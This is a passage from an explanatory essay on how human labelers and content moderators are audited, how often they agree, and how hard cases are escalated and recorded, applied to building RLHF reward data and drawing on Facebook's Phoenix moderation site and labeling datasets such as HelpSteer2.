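Gold labels are used to check whether workers are right, which none of these statistics can show. They are mixed into the ordinary work and can catch a mistake that every worker makes. They work only for questions that the rule-writers can answer in advance, and a wrong gold label penalizes the workers who are right. Workers' labels can also be compared with expert judgments. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that ordinary human labelers matched domain experts about 70 percent of the time.

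### The Phoenix accuracy score

The score used to judge Facebook's moderators in Phoenix was closer to percent agreement than to a test against gold labels, though it looked like the latter. The target for the weekly audits of 50 or 60 decisions was 95 percent, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92 percent when Newton published his article in February 2019.

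Facebook's "accuracy" score measured how often an auditor agreed with a moderator's decisions. Miguel, the moderator whose day Newton described, called the number "fake" because a decision to allow an obvious sale of heroin would count as correct if the auditor allowed it too.

He was right that the score misses shared mistakes, but it can also count correct decisions as errors. If a moderator and an auditor judge posts independently and are each right 96 percent of the time, they agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.96² + 0.04², or about 92 percent, of the time. A score of 92 could therefore come from moderators who were right more often than their target required, or from a site where everyone misunderstood the same rule.

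The audits were also small. On 50 decisions, two errors give a score of 96 percent and three give 94, so a moderator passes with at most two. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time has a 7.7 percent chance of making no errors, a 20.2 percent chance of making one and a 26.1 percent chance of making two, for a total of 54 percent. A moderator who exactly meets Facebook's standard therefore has a 46 percent chance of missing the target in any week. The table gives the same calculation for better and worse moderators, and for an audit four times as large.

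| How often the moderator is right | Chance of scoring below 95% on 50 decisions | Chance on 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 46% | 42% |
| 92% | 77% | over 90% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |

The larger audit hardly helps a moderator who is right 95 percent of the time, because someone that close to the target can score above or below it in any audit. It does protect a moderator who is right 98 percent of the time, who would probably miss the target at least once in three months if only 50 decisions were audited each week.

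Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, reports that Facebook generally set a stricter accuracy target of 98 percent for its moderation sites. Two former moderators in Dublin told him that their employer had let them go because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. If he was right, a score in the mid-90s was better than average. An audit of 50 decisions couldn't reliably have shown that they had fallen short of the target, since a moderator who is right 98 percent of the time scores 96 percent or less on about one such audit in four.

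Facebook could have learned a great deal about its rules from the same audits. With about 1,000 moderators on site, the auditors checked some 50,000 decisions a week. That was enough to show which rules moderators and auditors read differently, though 50 decisions per moderator were too few to rank one moderator against another. For a company that trains a reward model, a rule that many labelers misread is also more serious than one labeler's slips, so the company should sort its audit results by rule and type of question before sorting them by person.

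### How often labelers agree

Labelers agree much less often than Facebook expected its moderators and auditors to. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers on only about 63 percent of comparisons for the dataset the company published that year, which is unsurprising given how much they had left to the workers' judgment. If the two options are equally common, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.26. In 2023 Meta had people compare Llama 2 with other chatbots, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on AC2, a version of Gwet's statistic for graded scales.

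More recent figures vary just as widely. In *TaP* (2025), people who could choose either answer or a tie agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs of answers. *SocialArena* (2026) describes its labels as highly consistent because all three labelers chose the same one of four options for 39 percent of samples, compared with 6 percent expected from random guessing. The agreement between any two labelers is less impressive. Only two of the three agreed on another 53 percent of samples, so two labelers agreed about 57 percent of the time on average, equivalent to a kappa of roughly 0.42.

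People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had first called it "slightly better".

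Suppose each participant had a favorite in every pair and picked it 80 percent of the time. Their second choice would then match their first in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases, which is the observed figure. Two different people with the same favorites would also agree only 68 percent of the time. The study is small, and participants chose the answer they personally preferred, so a firm guideline might produce steadier choices. Still, it suggests that the 73 percent for InstructGPT was not far below what any two labelers could have achieved when the answers were close, however well OpenAI had trained them.

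The highest agreement figures come from datasets whose makers discarded many of the labels. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2*, the best documented of these, labelers scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 during the project and ended at 0.791.

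Several changes produced the first rise. The researchers and their vendor, Scale AI, clarified how the guideline applied to confusing cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the user's instructions were unclear. They brought in two more labelers when the first three disagreed strongly, and kept only the three scores closest to each other. The vendor reviewed every label at least twice and removed the work of labelers who often disagreed with others. The final rise came from dropping the roughly 10 percent of samples whose scores were still too far apart. In total, the team excluded about half of the labels it collected.

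Clarifying a guideline can make labelers more consistent, but discarding outlying scores only makes the remaining ones look consistent. If five labelers chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so a company that kept the three closest labels would record perfect agreement on every pair. Wang and colleagues used a finer scale and collected five scores only for some samples, so the effect on their data was smaller. But we can't tell from their kappa how much of the improvement came from clearer instructions.

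Nvidia followed a similar procedure for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels for each of more than 40,000 pairs, kept the three closest labels, and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute to the filtering as well as strict recruitment and quality control. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students as labelers, reported an alpha of 0.70, and removed the 15 percent of samples on which the students couldn't agree.

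Filtering may still produce better reward models. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two answers, a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent. The same base model scored 66.1 percent when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one labeler per answer. But HelpSteer2 also used answers from stronger chatbots, and its labelers saw the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra agreement.

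### Why labelers disagree

Whether a company should discard disagreement depends on what causes it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined HelpSteer2, with its discarded labels restored, and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Preferences counted as diverging when labelers chose different winners, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They diverged in 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

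If each of four labelers independently departs from the usual choice 12 percent of the time, at least one will do so on about 40 percent of pairs. The 39 percent therefore doesn't mean that 39 percent of labels were in dispute. Pairs on which labelers strongly preferred opposite answers were much less common, at 11 percent in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

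| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
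| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from labelers' individual preferences and not from mistakes. The table partly supports this. Length and format are the most common causes in HelpSteer2, and a labeler who likes short answers hasn't made an error. But errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in up to a quarter of the pairs, and some labelers probably missed them. The researchers also inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the labelers, and when three of the researchers independently classified the same examples, their kappa was just under 0.6.

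One of their examples shows how a single disagreement can have several explanations. A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. If one labeler picks the long answer and another picks the short one, the first may have skimmed both and assumed that the longer one was better, which is an error. The guideline may be to pick the more helpful answer, without specifying whether that means thorough or quick to read, which is ambiguity. Or both labelers may understand the guideline but want different things from a chatbot, which is a real difference.

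A company can find out why two labelers disagree by collecting a little more information. If it shows them the same pair of responses a week later and one of them switches, that labeler probably had no firm view. If both repeat their choices, the company can ask each of them what "helpful" means in this case. If their definitions differ, it can clarify the guideline and see whether the disagreement goes away. If the disagreement remains after these steps, the labelers most likely value different things.

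Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend checks of this kind in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but answers anyway. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person had relevant views but weighed balance against evasiveness differently each time. Of 44 cases in which someone gave the identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as similar to the Kanye case. These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers relied on their own judgment and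 had selected the cases for inconsistency.

Repeating a question to check a labeler's consistency doesn't reveal how the labeler interprets the guideline. A labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass a retest, and so will one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Only asking them how they read the guideline, or comparing their answers across many items, would reveal the difference.

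Discarding inconsistent labelers can also change the overall result. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the less consistent half rated them about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly every prompt close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter could favor strict raters even if they think no harder than the rest. A company that filters its labelers should check whose opinions it has removed.

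Experts can have lasting disagreements too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces mental health experts' disagreements about the safety of AI answers to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. Hiring better-qualified labelers would not have helped, since these labelers were already experts.

Sometimes the task format creates the disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each answer as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. Three people judged three answers to each prompt. For 79 percent of 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two of the answers, which a single-winner label would have hidden. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

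The 79 percent is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it seems. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study still shows that many pairs contain two good answers. When a labeler has to pick one of them, the label carries little information, and a second labeler may well pick the other.

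### When agreement destroys information

Pressing labelers to agree makes sense when their disagreement comes from error or ambiguity, because those can be corrected. When labelers really differ in opinion, it makes sense only if they are standing in for the company's designers, who can settle the matter in the guideline; otherwise, the disagreement is worth keeping.

If 60 labelers in 100 prefer the short answer about the necklace, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward model score about 0.4 higher than the long one, which is a mild preference. If the company takes a majority vote, or persuades the other 40 to change their minds, the training data show unanimous support for the short answer. No finite gap between the scores fits unanimous support perfectly, so training keeps pushing them apart until other examples counteract it or training ends. The chatbot then learns to treat the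 long answer as plainly wrong, even though the choice is a matter of taste.

Zhang and colleagues found this overconfidence in practice. They trained some reward models on majority votes and others on every individual label, and both kinds favored one answer on divisive pairs about as strongly as on pairs where labelers agreed. Training on individual labels made the models less confident overall, but did not enable them to identify divisive pairs. To identify those pairs, the researchers built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These were noticeably better at distinguishing divisive pairs from the rest.

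Methods of this kind differ in which disagreements they accept. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a range, but aims to model only disagreements that don't change which answer ranks higher. For example, one labeler might rate two answers as good and normal, while another rates them as good and bad. None of Zhang and colleagues' diverging pairs would qualify, because the labelers disagreed about which answer was better in every pair.

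### What pressure does to the labels

Managers can also obtain agreement in ways unrelated to the guideline. Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former employees for *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, The Guardian's investigation of GlobalLogic. One rater said that about six months after she started, the time allowed for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. She began to doubt the quality of her work. Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said that managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then within days began asking why she was so slow. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

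Moderators have described the same trade-off. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed Russian-language posts in Dublin, told Barrett that his daily target was 60 to 80 posts when he worked in Facebook's own building, with its experts nearby. After he moved to a building run by the contractor, the target rose to 350 and, he said, the quality of decisions fell. Facebook says its contractors don't enforce quotas.

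Rushing raters doesn't necessarily reduce their agreement. Two raters with no time to check the facts may both choose the wrong answer because it looks more thorough.

GlobalLogic also used consensus meetings to resolve disagreements. After a rater submitted a judgment, other raters judged the same case, and they met if their answers differed. According to one rater, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. If GlobalLogic kept only the final ratings, its records would show full agreement even when one rater had given in to the other.

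In Phoenix, moderators also talked through hard cases during breaking news, such as whether to remove a graphic image of a mass shooting. They sometimes settled on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor to correct it. Managers could do this because Facebook had already decided which answer was right. When two raters disagree about which of two good responses is more helpful, there may be no right answer for a manager to give.

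Some workers avoid the judgment altogether by having AI do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for this. One contractor said that managers had caught "tons" among thousands of workers. Mercor, one of the suppliers, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Other contractors look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. An internal document tells them not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell the people they check which signs raised suspicion.

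A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random without paying attention, and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. Cox doesn't report that anyone found out. The contractor wondered whether this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The random choices probably didn't, because scattered errors barely change a reward model's scores.

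Using AI is more harmful, and agreement statistics can hide it. In *TaP*, people agreed with one another on nearly 80 percent of pairs, while AI models agreed with one another on more than 90 percent. Labelers who secretly consult chatbots will therefore tend to match each other better than labelers who do the work themselves. A company that rewards agreement could promote the chatbot users it means to dismiss, and unknowingly fill its reward data with a chatbot's preferences instead of human ones.

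### Comparing the remedies

One way companies can improve consistency is to hold calibration sessions, in which labelers judge the same pairs alone and then discuss their reasons with someone who wrote the guideline. These sessions resemble GlobalLogic's consensus meetings, but the discussion should lead to changes in the guideline. The company should keep the labels people gave before the discussion, so that a forceful colleague can't influence the data.

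Calibration is most useful for resolving ambiguity. HelpSteer2 provides some evidence for this, since agreement rose after the researchers clarified difficult cases, though they made several other changes at the same time. Calibration could also help companies that use more than one vendor. In HelpSteer3, labelers from Scale AI usually called one answer clearly better, while those from a second vendor, Translated, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier. Giving both groups the same few hundred pairs would have shown which explanation was right, if some of Scale AI's labelers could read the languages Translated handled.

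Blind double labeling, which means sending some pairs to a second labeler without telling either person, is the most direct way to measure agreement. A small overlap is enough to find serious problems. On 50 shared pairs, a labeler who chooses at random will match a typical colleague on about 25, an honest one on 36 or 37, and a saboteur who always picks the worse answer on far fewer. The method can't expose errors that both labelers share or distinguish a careless labeler from one with unusual but steady tastes. Sending a few pairs back to the *same* labeler helps with the second problem, because careless people also contradict themselves.

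Larger audits are better for finding errors that labelers share, but an auditor with the same misunderstanding will approve those errors. Because audits are expensive, a company could check a modest number of each person's decisions, combine several weeks of results before judging anyone, and focus the remaining audits on the types of question where labelers and auditors disagree most often.

The easiest remedy is to keep every individual label instead of only the winning one. A company can still take a majority vote later, and it keeps a record of how labelers split, which can't be recovered from the vote alone. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of each answer to open-ended requests and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when differences in quality were subtle or people disagreed about them. One label per answer would not have shown where people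 disagreed.

In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Describing the basis for each preference helped prevent this. If one labeler chose the short answer about the necklace for its brevity and another chose the long one for its detail, their labels seem to contradict each other if their reasons aren't recorded. Nvidia asked HelpSteer3's labelers to justify every choice in a sentence or two, and Project Lily's contractors write critiques, so both projects have the material to record what each labeler was judging.

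## Escalating hard cases and recording the answers

Escalation means passing a hard case to someone with more expertise or authority. If the company records that person's decision and expects later workers to follow it, the decision becomes a precedent. Facebook's contractor in Phoenix had a procedure for asking questions and a long record of past answers, but few of the moderators' questions seem to have reached the people who could change the rules.

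### The ladder in Phoenix

A moderator who was unsure about a post raised a hand, and a "subject matter expert" walked over to help. Newton explains that the expert was another contractor, who knew the policies better and earned a dollar an hour more. Cognizant's team leaders and managers ranked above the experts. Facebook's own policy staff ranked above them and usually issued official changes every other Wednesday.

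People at each level had a reason not to pass questions up. Asking the expert took time, and managers tracked each moderator's output. Every moderator Newton asked about this said that managers discouraged them from raising issues with Facebook, apparently because too many questions might annoy the client.

The posts kept coming, so people at Cognizant made up answers themselves. For example, Facebook's standards did not explicitly prohibit images of erotic asphyxiation. According to three former moderators, a team leader announced that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin of the person being choked.

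Moderators could apply this rule at a glance, like the rules Facebook preferred. But one team leader had invented it, and Facebook had moderators at more than 20 sites, where other team leaders could draw the line elsewhere. The weekly audits might have missed the problem if Cognizant's auditors followed the same improvised rule.

Rule writers who receive few questions may also conclude that their rules are clear. Phoenix's moderators made about 1.5 million decisions a week, so if the rules didn't settle just one in 1,000, the moderators would have met about 1,500 unsettled posts a week. Facebook's policy staff couldn't have answered each one separately, so Cognizant had to filter them, but it could have grouped similar questions and told Facebook how often each came up.

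### Known Questions

Facebook recorded many of its answers in Known Questions, a 15,000-word document that supplemented the internal guidelines with advice on difficult points. Newton compares it to the Talmud, the body of commentary on Jewish law. It worked as a system of precedent, because moderators who met a familiar problem could look up the earlier answer. Moderators at every site could use the same answers, and an example can show how a rule applies to a case that its wording doesn't clearly cover.

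The drawback was that Known Questions alone was as long as Facebook's whole rulebook had been in 2013. It would take about an hour to read, and Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post. Moderators also had to check this separate document against the guidelines every day, until Facebook merged the two in 2018 to make searching easier.

Better searching doesn't help when a new case differs slightly from the recorded one. A moderator who sees a belt around someone's neck can't tell whether the choking rule applies, because the rule doesn't include the reason for it, which could be injury, consent or sexual content. A precedent should therefore record the reason for a decision as well as the result. Facebook later got precedents of this kind from its Oversight Board, an outside panel that publishes reasoned rulings on some of the company's decisions.

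### Moderators who helped make the rules

Moderators at a smaller company asked questions much more freely. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (2023), Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 employees of a mid-size social platform in late 2020, which they gave the pseudonym FanBase. The platform had millions of chat rooms and a moderation team of about 40 people, all employed directly. Their pay averaged $90,000 a year, compared with $28,800 for a moderator in Phoenix. Established moderators handled 500 reports a week, a third of Miguel's load.

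FanBase moderators could ask questions in the team's chat room or at a manager's office hours. Before deleting a very large room, they had to get a "plus one" from a colleague in a separate channel for second opinions, even when they felt sure. Someone who is confident and wrong won't ask for help, so FanBase required a second opinion where a mistake would affect the most people.

The moderators also helped make policy. Jordan Davis, the head of policy, wanted them to think like federal judges, who decide the case in front of them but can also strike down a bad law. After the 2020 US election, the team spent an hour or two debating what to do about chat rooms that spread false claims that it was stolen. They discussed whether to act against individual users or whole rooms, and whether their left-leaning politics were affecting their judgment. Adrian Williams, an analyst who took part, didn't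 think they reached a real conclusion, but believed they ended up warning some users. Roberts and colleagues describe the debate as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation.

This way of working became harder as the team grew. Amir Bahar, who joined when it had about a dozen members, remembered ten people sitting in a circle, agreeing on something and walking away without writing it down. Sixteen new analysts who arrived during the pandemic had missed those conversations. The company set up a formal policy team, partly to standardize decisions.

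The interviews show that moderators felt free to ask, but they don't show that FanBase made better decisions than Facebook. FanBase and Phoenix differed in pay, workload, direct employment and influence over policy, so it is also unclear which of these mattered most. Direct employment probably explains part of the difference, since FanBase had no outsourcing managers who worried about annoying a client.

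### Chat rooms for labelers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a labeling team of about the same size for InstructGPT. Labelers could use the project's shared chat room to ask the people who had written each rule what it was for, and they could skip a prompt if it was very unclear what the user wanted.

Early in the project, the researchers asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but labelers couldn't judge this well because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. When many labelers struggle with the same question, rewriting it is more efficient than settling each case.

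There is less evidence that Anthropic used its Slack channel to discuss hard cases, as Coyne believes it did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a narrower use of the channel. Anthropic invited selected workers to it to make sure that their pay was fair and to let them report problems. For example, workers pointed out that some models responded slowly, and Anthropic raised their pay. Anthropic and the workers may have discussed hard cases there too, but Coyne's worry about the workers' independence depends on how often they did.

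Chat rooms give quick answers, but a labeler who joins a month later may never see them. FanBase outgrew informal discussion at about 40 people, and OpenAI's Project Lily is many times larger. Under the guides Cox saw, Project Lily's contractors must escalate personal information and safety concerns, which they can often recognize from the prompt alone. They have more trouble noticing when they don't know enough to judge an answer, and Google stopped letting raters who did notice this pass the task on.

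### When labelers have to answer

Until December 2024, Google's instructions told raters at GlobalLogic to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, in coding or math for example. After that, raters had to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that they could still skip a prompt only if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful enough to require a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had improved accuracy by "giving it to someone with more expertise".

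Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That's fair, because someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still tell whether an answer about heart valves is readable. But the partial rating is useful only if Google keeps the note and doesn't treat the rating as a judgment of accuracy. The change also affected a lot of work. In September 2025, a rater told Bansal that he got several questions a day he wasn't qualified to handle, including one on astrophysics that he had to check for accuracy.

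A simple calculation shows what forced answers can do to reward data. Suppose 100 labelers compare two answers about a drug, but only 20 know enough to judge, and 18 of those choose the correct answer. The result depends on what the other 80 do:

| What the other 80 labelers do | Labels for the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Say that they can't judge | 18 of 20 | 2.2 |
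| Choose at random | 58 of 100 | 0.3 |
| Choose the wrong answer 70% of the time, because it looks more thorough | 42 of 100 | −0.3 |

Guesses based on appearance can lead a reward model to score wrong answers above correct ones, whereas random guesses only reduce the correct answer's lead. Bai and colleagues found evidence of workers judging by appearance. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which look like sources to anyone who doesn't click on them.

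Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting labelers choose "unsure" or "cannot judge". They point out that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". Labelers may be especially likely to answer without a real opinion on technical subjects. In the PluriHarms data, one person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a rating of zero to an equivalent request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues would never penalize labelers for using these options, but would track how often they do, because frequent use may reveal an ambiguous item or unclear criteria. They base the recommendation on survey research and haven't tested whether it produces a better reward model.

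Labelers may choose "unsure" to avoid pairs that take effort, which would leave the company with labels mostly on easy questions. The company can check for this by giving some of the skipped pairs to other labelers with the same background. If they have no trouble answering, the first labeler may be avoiding work.

Another problem is that "unsure" can mean several things, which call for different responses. Separate options would let the company send each case to the right person:

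| Labeler's reason | Who handles the case | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Nobody | The company records a tie |
| "I don't know enough about this subject" | Someone who does | The expert's label replaces the blank |
| The guideline is unclear or contradicts itself | The person who wrote it | It waits for a ruling |
| The user's request is unclear | A second labeler | The company drops the pair if both are stuck |
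| The prompt contains personal information or a sign of danger | Privacy or safety staff | The pair leaves the labeling queue |

Anthropic's 2022 project had a partial substitute for these options. Workers indicated how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers left out comparisons with the weakest preference. This removes near-ties and some guesses without separating the two, and it keeps labels from workers who strongly prefer a wrong answer.

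If a company has recruited a representative group of people for their opinions, it should record their disagreements rather than escalate them.

### Case repositories

*Case Repositories* (2023), by Feng, Chen and colleagues, proposes a more systematic way to build up precedents for AI. The process starts with questions that people might ask a chatbot in a particular field. Experts identify which details would change a good answer, a language model writes variations of the questions, and members of the public judge them. In the earlier paracetamol overdose example, the variations might change the number of tablets or the hours since the person took them. A set of variations shows labelers where a ruling stops applying, which a single case can't do.

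*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared decisions based on similar past cases with decisions based on written rules. Precedents generally brought the decisions of both people and language models closer to those of the group whose standards they were trying to apply. This is encouraging for labeling guidelines, although the experiment tested individual decisions, not a chatbot trained on them.

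### A question about bladder cancer

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a GlobalLogic rater whom Bansal interviewed, once had to enter details about chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She had no expertise in the subject, and she imagined someone newly diagnosed sitting in a car, reading her work. She was editing rather than comparing answers, but a labeler could easily face a comparison on the same subject.

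Suppose a user's father has bladder cancer that has grown into the muscle, and his kidneys work poorly. The user asks whether her father should have cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, before surgery. Answer A recommends the drug in a full page with headings and links, and also covers recovery from surgery. Answer B is a short paragraph. It explains that cisplatin can damage the kidneys, so doctors often avoid it for patients like him, and suggests asking the oncologist about alternatives.

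The labeler has no medical training. She records that answer A is better organized, marks the accuracy of both answers as "I don't know enough about this subject", and leaves the overall choice blank. The system saves both answers, the order in which she saw them, and the guideline version she used. The time she spent doesn't count against her.

A senior labeler searches the recorded cases and finds nothing about cancer drugs. Like the experts in Phoenix, he knows the guideline well, but he knows no more about cisplatin than she does. He records his search and sends the pair to two cancer specialists without choosing an answer.

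The specialists judge the pair separately, without seeing each other's answers. Both find that A overlooks the danger to the kidneys. They record the error with a supporting medical source, and their decision on the facts is final. If they had disagreed, the company would have asked a third specialist or left the pair out.

One specialist adds that A answers more of the user's question. The guideline asks for both accuracy and completeness but doesn't rank them, and medical knowledge can't settle which matters more. **The guideline's author** has to decide, and she writes a ruling:

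*Case: A user asks about a cancer drug for a relative with poor kidney function. Answer A is more complete but misses a serious risk. Answer B is short and correct.*
*Ruling: Choose B.*
*Reason: An error that could lead to harmful treatment matters more than missing detail.*
*Limit: This does not cover harmless errors, such as the wrong year for a drug's approval.*
*Decided by: The guideline's author, on the advice of two cancer specialists. Review in six months.*

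The ruling has a review date because cancer treatment changes. It appears next to the health rule and on the screen whenever a prompt asks about medication. Labelers also judge two practice pairs, one that the ruling covers and one outside its limit. The labeler who first asked gets a reply explaining the decision, so she can see that asking was worthwhile. From then on, questions about cancer drugs go directly to the specialists, even if a labeler feels sure of the answer.

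The company can check a sample of its earlier health labels rather than reopen them all. It finds the comparisons where the prompt was about a treatment and the labeler had no medical training, and gives the specialists a random 100. If they reverse three, the company can correct those and probably leave the rest alone. If they reverse 30, it should send them the whole group. It keeps the old labels on file with the new ones, because mixing labels made under different rules creates other problems.

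Giving one pair this much attention makes sense only if the company reuses the ruling, so the reason and the limit matter more than the label.

### How often labelers should escalate

The right escalation rate varies by project, but data on disagreement give a rough benchmark. In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the diverging pairs involved an unclear request, or roughly 5 to 8 percent of all pairs. If labelers working on similar material escalate less than 1 percent of their tasks, they are probably settling most of the unclear ones themselves.

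A high escalation rate is most informative when the company calculates it separately for each rule. If labelers escalate 5 percent of tasks overall but 20 percent of those under one rule, something is wrong with that rule or with how the company assigns the work. The labelers' reasons will usually show which. If most say the rule is unclear, its author should rewrite it. If most say they lack the necessary knowledge, the rule may be fine, but the company is assigning the tasks to the wrong people. It seems sensible to start reading the cases when the rate for any one rule exceeds 10 percent, though no study has established that threshold.

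A low escalation rate is harder to interpret, since it can mean either that the rules are clear or that labelers are afraid to ask. The company can find out which by planting cases it knows the guideline can't settle. Suppose labelers escalate 2 percent of their ordinary tasks and 80 percent of the planted ones. If real hard cases are as easy to recognize as planted ones, about 2.5 percent of ordinary tasks are hard, and labelers report most of them. If labelers still escalate 2 percent of ordinary tasks but only 10 percent of the planted ones, then probably about 20 percent of ordinary tasks are hard and labelers are guessing on about nine in ten of those.

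Comparing vendors can also reveal whether managers are holding back questions. If two vendors receive the same mix of tasks and one sends a tenth as many questions, its labelers may be more sure of the rules, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Facebook could have compared its moderation sites this way, then asked moderators at the sites that sent the fewest questions, without their managers in the room, what happened when they had one.

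## Changing the rules without mixing old and new labels

When a platform changes a moderation rule, it can usually leave its old decisions alone. But a company that rewrites a labeling guideline has to deal with its old labels, because otherwise its reward model trains on old and new labels together and learns two rules at once. This mixing is one form of version drift. In the other form, workers gradually start to apply the same wording differently.

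### How Facebook changed a rule

Facebook had an elaborate process for changing its rules. Kettemann and Schulz (2020), in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*, describe it from the inside. Kettemann spent a week with the company's Product Policy team in August 2019, then joined meetings online and interviewed staff until December. The two researchers followed fifteen rule changes, which went through roughly these steps:

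1. Staff collect signs that a rule needs attention, from moderation teams, quality checks, research and public debate.
2. The Product Policy team picks a problem and assigns a coordinator, who introduces it at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 employees at headquarters and 75 in other offices.
3. A working group reviews the research and consults academics and civil society groups, mostly in private video calls. Senior managers also give feedback.
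4. The group rehearses its proposal and takes it to a later Forum, which weighs the alternatives and adopts a change or rejects it.
5. Facebook settles the final wording, writes training materials, adapts the moderators' software and trains them. Then the rule goes live.

Late in 2019 the team was also testing a way to rank proposals by how much harm a problem caused, how common it was, how much people disagreed about it, and whether the new rule would overload moderators. Important proposals would normally go to the Forum. Less important but divisive ones could instead become updates to operational guidance and training materials, so Facebook could change what moderators did without changing its public standards.

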